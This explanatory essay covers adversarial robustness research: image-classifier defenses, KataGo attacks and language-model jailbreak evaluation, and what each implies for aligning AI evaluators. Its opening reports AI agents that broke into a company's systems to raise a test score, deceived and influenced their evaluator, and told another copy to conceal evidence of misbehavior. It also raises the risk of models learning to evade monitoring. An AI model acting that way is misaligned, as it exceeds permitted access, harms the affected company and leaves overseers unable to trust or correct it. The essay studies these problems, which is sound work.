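In attack-model terms, these agents left the action space their developers had permitted. Like a perturbation budget, a rule in a task description limits an agent that follows it, but limits other agents only if something enforces it. Leaving the permitted space is enough for the search argument, because a system can do harm while pursuing a high score without wanting to harm anyone.

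The strategic argument also assumes a hidden goal, but an agent that breaks into a company's computers to do better on a test may have no plans beyond the test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

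That explanation doesn't require the agent to hate people or to have a secret long-term goal, but it is only partly comforting. An agent that will deceive its evaluator to finish an ordinary task has already learned some of the behavior that the strategic argument describes. To find out whether it would also deceive for a goal of its own, investigators would have to look at how training produced the behavior. METR has asked AI companies to investigate serious incidents in this way, preferably with independent researchers involved.

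METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and METR thought this suggested that more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would also have been noticed. But in some of these incidents, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR warns that if a later model appears to misbehave much less, it may have learned to behave better or only to avoid detection. Outside testers couldn't tell which from ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

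## What failure on small perturbations implies for the harder problem

After more than a decade of work, the best image classifiers still often fail when someone makes changes too faint to notice. One might infer that nobody could protect an evaluator from a capable AI system that can submit anything. This inference accepts the 2018 critique that the standard attacker is unrealistically weak, but draws a more worrying conclusion from it. If that attacker still often succeeds, a less restricted one should succeed more easily.

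That follows only if resisting small changes is an easier version of the problem that misaligned AI poses.

### Nine thousand papers

Carlini put this case to alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, at a July 2024 workshop in Vienna summarized in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). He warned them with the example of his own field, whose researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He told the audience that their problem was harder and that they might have less time.

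Carlini's main example was a defense published earlier that year at a top computer security conference. The defended classifier labeled 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the defenders' own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to make a classifier worse, so he changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

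Carlini didn't name the defense in the talk, but it was probably Sabre, since the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory* lists a paper he wrote in 2024 about breaking Sabre by fixing one line of code.

The story shows how badly researchers can test their own work, even where testing is unusually easy. Nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs, but anyone who can train a neural network can attack it with much the same calculation. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers worked. But even a hundred broken defenses don't show that the problem has no solution if their designers all made similar mistakes.

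Carlini's other evidence is harder to explain away. In 2020 other researchers released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that made scores comparable. The best accuracy under attack had been rising in roughly a straight line, but progress then slowed sharply. Carlini said that extending the earlier trend would have predicted about 90% by 2024.

### The best score so far

RobustBench ranks defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives the highest robust accuracy among each year's listed networks.

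| Year of publication | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The record rose by about 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 over the next four years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10.

Bunzel reports a score of 75.28% for the most robust model, but a better attack lowered it to 73.10%. That model is the 73.71% network with a component that its designers added after training to weaken adversarial changes, so under the better attack it scored slightly lower than the network without the component. The same component had raised a different network's score to 72.08%, and a better attack lowered that to 68.94%.

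So the plateau is real, at least among the networks that researchers have submitted. But 100% may be the wrong goal, so the plateau might give a false idea of how far those networks still have to go.

### Images that fool people too

The record holder comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). To measure how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data, the researchers trained hundreds of networks and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to choose efficient settings for a larger network. They also extrapolated the curves and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training images.

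To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labeled these images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have been right about every image the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

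Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few raters could see what the original label described. Most of these images showed no clear object. In 39% of them, the attack led the network and most raters to confidently make the same mistake. A classifier that agreed perfectly with people would be marked wrong on all of these images.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
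|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores but still leaves a gap of 17 points. The comparison also favors people, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, and nobody can run gradient descent on a person to find the changes that would fool them most. The human score is also a weak benchmark because it comes from only three raters, all of whom worked on the project.

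The computation needed to close the gap may be the more discouraging result. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that existing methods would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to reach human performance, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors. Their record network used a little over 10^21. The estimate could be badly wrong because it extends a curve across nearly nine factors of ten, and a better training method would make it obsolete. Still, the estimate is for a simple task, sorting thumbnail photographs into ten categories.

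### Is the small problem really easier?

The inference from small changes to unlimited search compares two different demands. Let f be the system, T the set of test images and y(x) the right answer for x. As before, 𝒳 is everything that anyone could feed to the system. Let C(x) be the set of answers to x that would be catastrophic. Solving the small problem completely would mean

$$f(x+\delta)=y(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in T\text{ and every }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

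while avoiding catastrophe means

$$f(x)\notin C(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal{X}$$

Avoiding catastrophe involves every possible input, far more than robustness to small perturbations does, but it may rule out only a few answers to each input instead of all but one.

Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 possible doses of a drug, and the ten largest would kill the patient. If the program always picks a nonlethal dose next to the right one, it gets every dose wrong but never picks one that would kill. A hospital could even guarantee that no adversarial input leads to a lethal dose by fitting a pump that can't deliver the ten largest doses. So a failure to get exact answers under attack doesn't imply a failure to prevent disasters.

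The pump works because the hospital can list the lethal doses in advance. Developers have no such list for the plans of a very capable AI system, so they need an evaluator to recognize the bad ones. If the system searches for the plan with the highest score, the evaluator has to score a great many plans roughly correctly, including unfamiliar ones. This restores much of the first demand and applies it to a far larger set of inputs.

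Carlini drew the line in about the same place. He advised alignment researchers to make sure the problem they chose wasn't one that contains the whole adversarial example problem, "because if it is, you're going to lose." He also conceded that his own field might have chosen too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and letting them change every pixel.

Some evidence suggests that requiring an exact answer is part of the difficulty. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into a hundred categories instead of ten, and RobustBench uses the same perturbation budget for both. Across the defended networks that Bunzel reviewed, attacks reduced average accuracy from 87.49% to 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.61% to 32.12% on CIFAR-100, so they spoiled about 39% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 52% on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer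 training images per category, and different networks entered each ranking, so the number of categories may explain only part of the difference.

If fewer permitted answers make the problem harder, a system that only has to avoid one kind of answer might be easier to defend. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that some researchers think this is true of language models. An image classifier should label a picture "guacamole" if it shows guacamole but not if it shows a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because people can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. Some new defenses look for signs of a forbidden answer inside the network, but similar methods for detecting adversarial images eventually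 failed.

Ziegler's injury classifier is a more direct test, because it had to catch only one kind of bad output and could reject harmless sentences to be safe. It still fell well short of the reliability the researchers wanted. The contest to tell birds from bicycles also made the task easier by letting models decline to classify some images, but even its warm-up proved hard.

Both projects had little money and few people compared with the research on small perturbations, which spans thousands of papers. The two projects' results suggest that the problem remains under a weaker demand, but it's too early to say that this demand is just as hard to meet.

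### Squiggles and capacity

The 2018 exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* is about whether the errors behind adversarial examples will ever disappear. Yudkowsky, commenting on a summary of Christiano's research plans, named this one of two critical points on which they differed.

Yudkowsky expected that by the time anyone was trying to build general AI with machine learning, every competitive method trained by gradient descent would still have "squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. He said he was cheering on Goodfellow to prove him wrong, and would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if he could make good use of it.

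Christiano's more hopeful guess about adversarial training was conditional, because he thought a network probably has to be larger, and so needs more data, to classify every perturbation of natural images correctly than to get most of them right.

The two predictions don't quite conflict. Christiano's was about changes to natural images, with no limit on the size of the network, while Yudkowsky's was about whatever a powerful intelligence could find in a method efficient enough to compete with others.

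The evidence for Christiano's view comes from how attacks change after adversarial training. An attack on an ordinary network adds what looks like static. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network to read handwritten digits. Small changes seldom fooled it, and the larger changes that did would make sense to a person. The attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or part of the left side of an 8 to make a 3.

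The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues are stronger evidence. Their networks had trained only against changes of up to 10 in ℓ2 size, but attacks on them of up to 30 also changed which animal people saw. The networks seem to have learned something about what people see that carried over to changes three times as large as any in training.

Another result in the essay helps explain why this might work. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong answers they had been built to produce. A photograph of a bird, for instance, might be faintly altered so that a network classified it as a bicycle, and then labelled "bicycle". The network trained on these examples still did well on ordinary photographs, so the faint patterns must carry real information about what is in a picture, even though people don't notice them. On this account, a network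 that relies on these patterns has learned something true about its training data that its developers didn't want it to use, rather than malfunctioned, and adversarial training trains it not to use them.

This explanation is hopeful for image classifiers but less so for evaluators. Even a pattern that predicts good plans in the training data stops predicting them when a search produces plans that have the pattern but aren't good.

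Nobody in these experiments searched the whole space of images for ones that the network would confidently classify as a dog but a person would find meaningless. Gaziv and colleagues started from real photographs and changed each one by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Their participants saw each image for less than a second and had to name an animal. A wider search matters because Gilmer and colleagues later fooled Mądry's digit network by drawing a single line across the image. That network had learned to classify digits much as people do, but only under the kind of change it had trained on.

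The experiments also show that some attacks on a trained network fool people, but not that all of them do. In the figures from Bartoldson and colleagues, raters could still recognize 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. Given its accuracy on ordinary images, the network would have missed up to 632 of those 1,902 without any attack. By this rough count, the attack caused at least 1,270 errors that people mostly didn't share. Even the most robust network therefore has plenty of squiggles within a very small distance of ordinary photographs.

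So far Yudkowsky's prediction has held. Christiano's hasn't been refuted, because he made it conditional on enough capacity and data, and the predicted limit of about 90% matches what people achieved. If that match isn't a coincidence, a large enough network would make roughly the errors that people make, though it may be too expensive to build.

Even complete success would leave a problem for people who hope to use such networks as evaluators. If the only remaining ways to fool the network also fool people, a search against the network would turn up the plans most likely to deceive the developers who check the results.

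### Attacks that only use legal moves

In a board game, an opponent may play any legal move, so attacks have no perturbation budget. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack changed the right answer.

For that reason, the attacks on the Go program KataGo test the reply about unlimited search more cleanly than attacks that use photographs. KataGo plays better than any human, but a program trained to beat it succeeded, even against a hardened version.

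Hardening can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too expensive for most attackers. It may protect less against a misaligned system searching for flaws in the reward model, since companies usually spend far more on training the main system than on training the reward model.

Go is still closer to image classification than to avoiding catastrophe in one respect, because a program has to keep finding good moves for the whole game and one blunder can lose it. We can infer little from the result about a system that could decline to play when a position looked strange. But the result does show that errors of this kind also occur outside image classifiers and can persist in a system that is better than people at its task.

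### Language models and the missing yardstick

Language models are closer than image classifiers to the systems that alignment researchers worry about, and attackers can type whatever they like. Two 2025 papers conclude that researchers understand the robustness of language models less well than that of image classifiers. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. Carlini is a co-author of that paper, so it isn't an independent check on his talk. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by a different group, reaches similar conclusions.

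Success rates depend heavily on who is attacking. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even against models without any special defense, and human attackers do better. Combining human-written prompts with automated search brought success rates close to 100% in 2024. In the work on compute limits, which tested small open models in 2026, attacks could reach 50% success with modest computing power.

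Automated attacks on language models still fail without a lot of human help, even when there is no limit on how much they can change the input. This is surprising because an attacker with no such limit always wins with images, since they can swap in a different picture. Researchers used this fact to check their own tests. If a defense seemed to survive an unlimited attack, the attack had to be faulty. That check doesn't work for language models. Text is harder to search automatically because it is made of separate words, so an attacker can't nudge it slightly in the direction of a gradient, and because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length.

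A search can therefore be poor even when nothing limits what it may try. For weak optimizers, this counts against the most pessimistic reading of the reply. It is less reassuring about capable ones, because human attackers have found the errors, and a capable AI system might search more like a person than like the automated attacks of 2024.

Low attack success rates also don't mean that a model is robust. If people keep finding failures that automated attacks miss, scores based on those attacks overstate robustness, a point made in both 2025 papers.

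#### What counts as a failure

A program can check an image classifier's answer against the label, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and people disagree. Even well-meaning raters may not know whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Some tests count copying copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some models do this without any attack because their developers never trained them not to. Scores on these tests therefore reflect both how a model behaves under attack and what its developers wanted it to do.

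Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, including useless ones. An attack that fools the chatbot may also fool the judge. A defense could also run the same judge on its own outputs and block whatever it flags as harmful. That defense would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful replies.

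This last case is a small-scale example of the search argument, in which researchers do the searching. Anyone who keeps adjusting a defense until it passes a flawed evaluator is optimizing against that evaluator, even if nobody intends it.

At the Vienna workshop, Adam Gleave asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because an image classifier takes in up to a million numbers that can vary continuously, while a prompt may have a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. But he didn't think anyone knew how to check a defense for a language model, so someone could solve the problem without others being able to tell.

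Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to attack in general than older ones, as some researchers argue. But they think security in the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under some attack. How much that matters depends on the stakes. A model that gives an attacker one rude reply out of a million is doing well, but an AI system that can do irreversible damage needs a stricter standard.

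#### Going back to smaller problems

Both groups want researchers to work on narrower, measurable questions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download. Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have little hope of doing so on vaguer ones.

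This argument also reasons from small problems to large ones, but it is stronger because it concerns whether researchers can tell a working defense from a broken one. A field that struggles to do this when a program can check every answer will probably struggle more when nobody agrees on the answers. The argument doesn't require the small problem to be easier in every respect.

The recommendation is consistent with what Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018, though it might look like a return to the artificial games they criticized. They objected to presenting those games as security, and Rando and colleagues ask every paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding.
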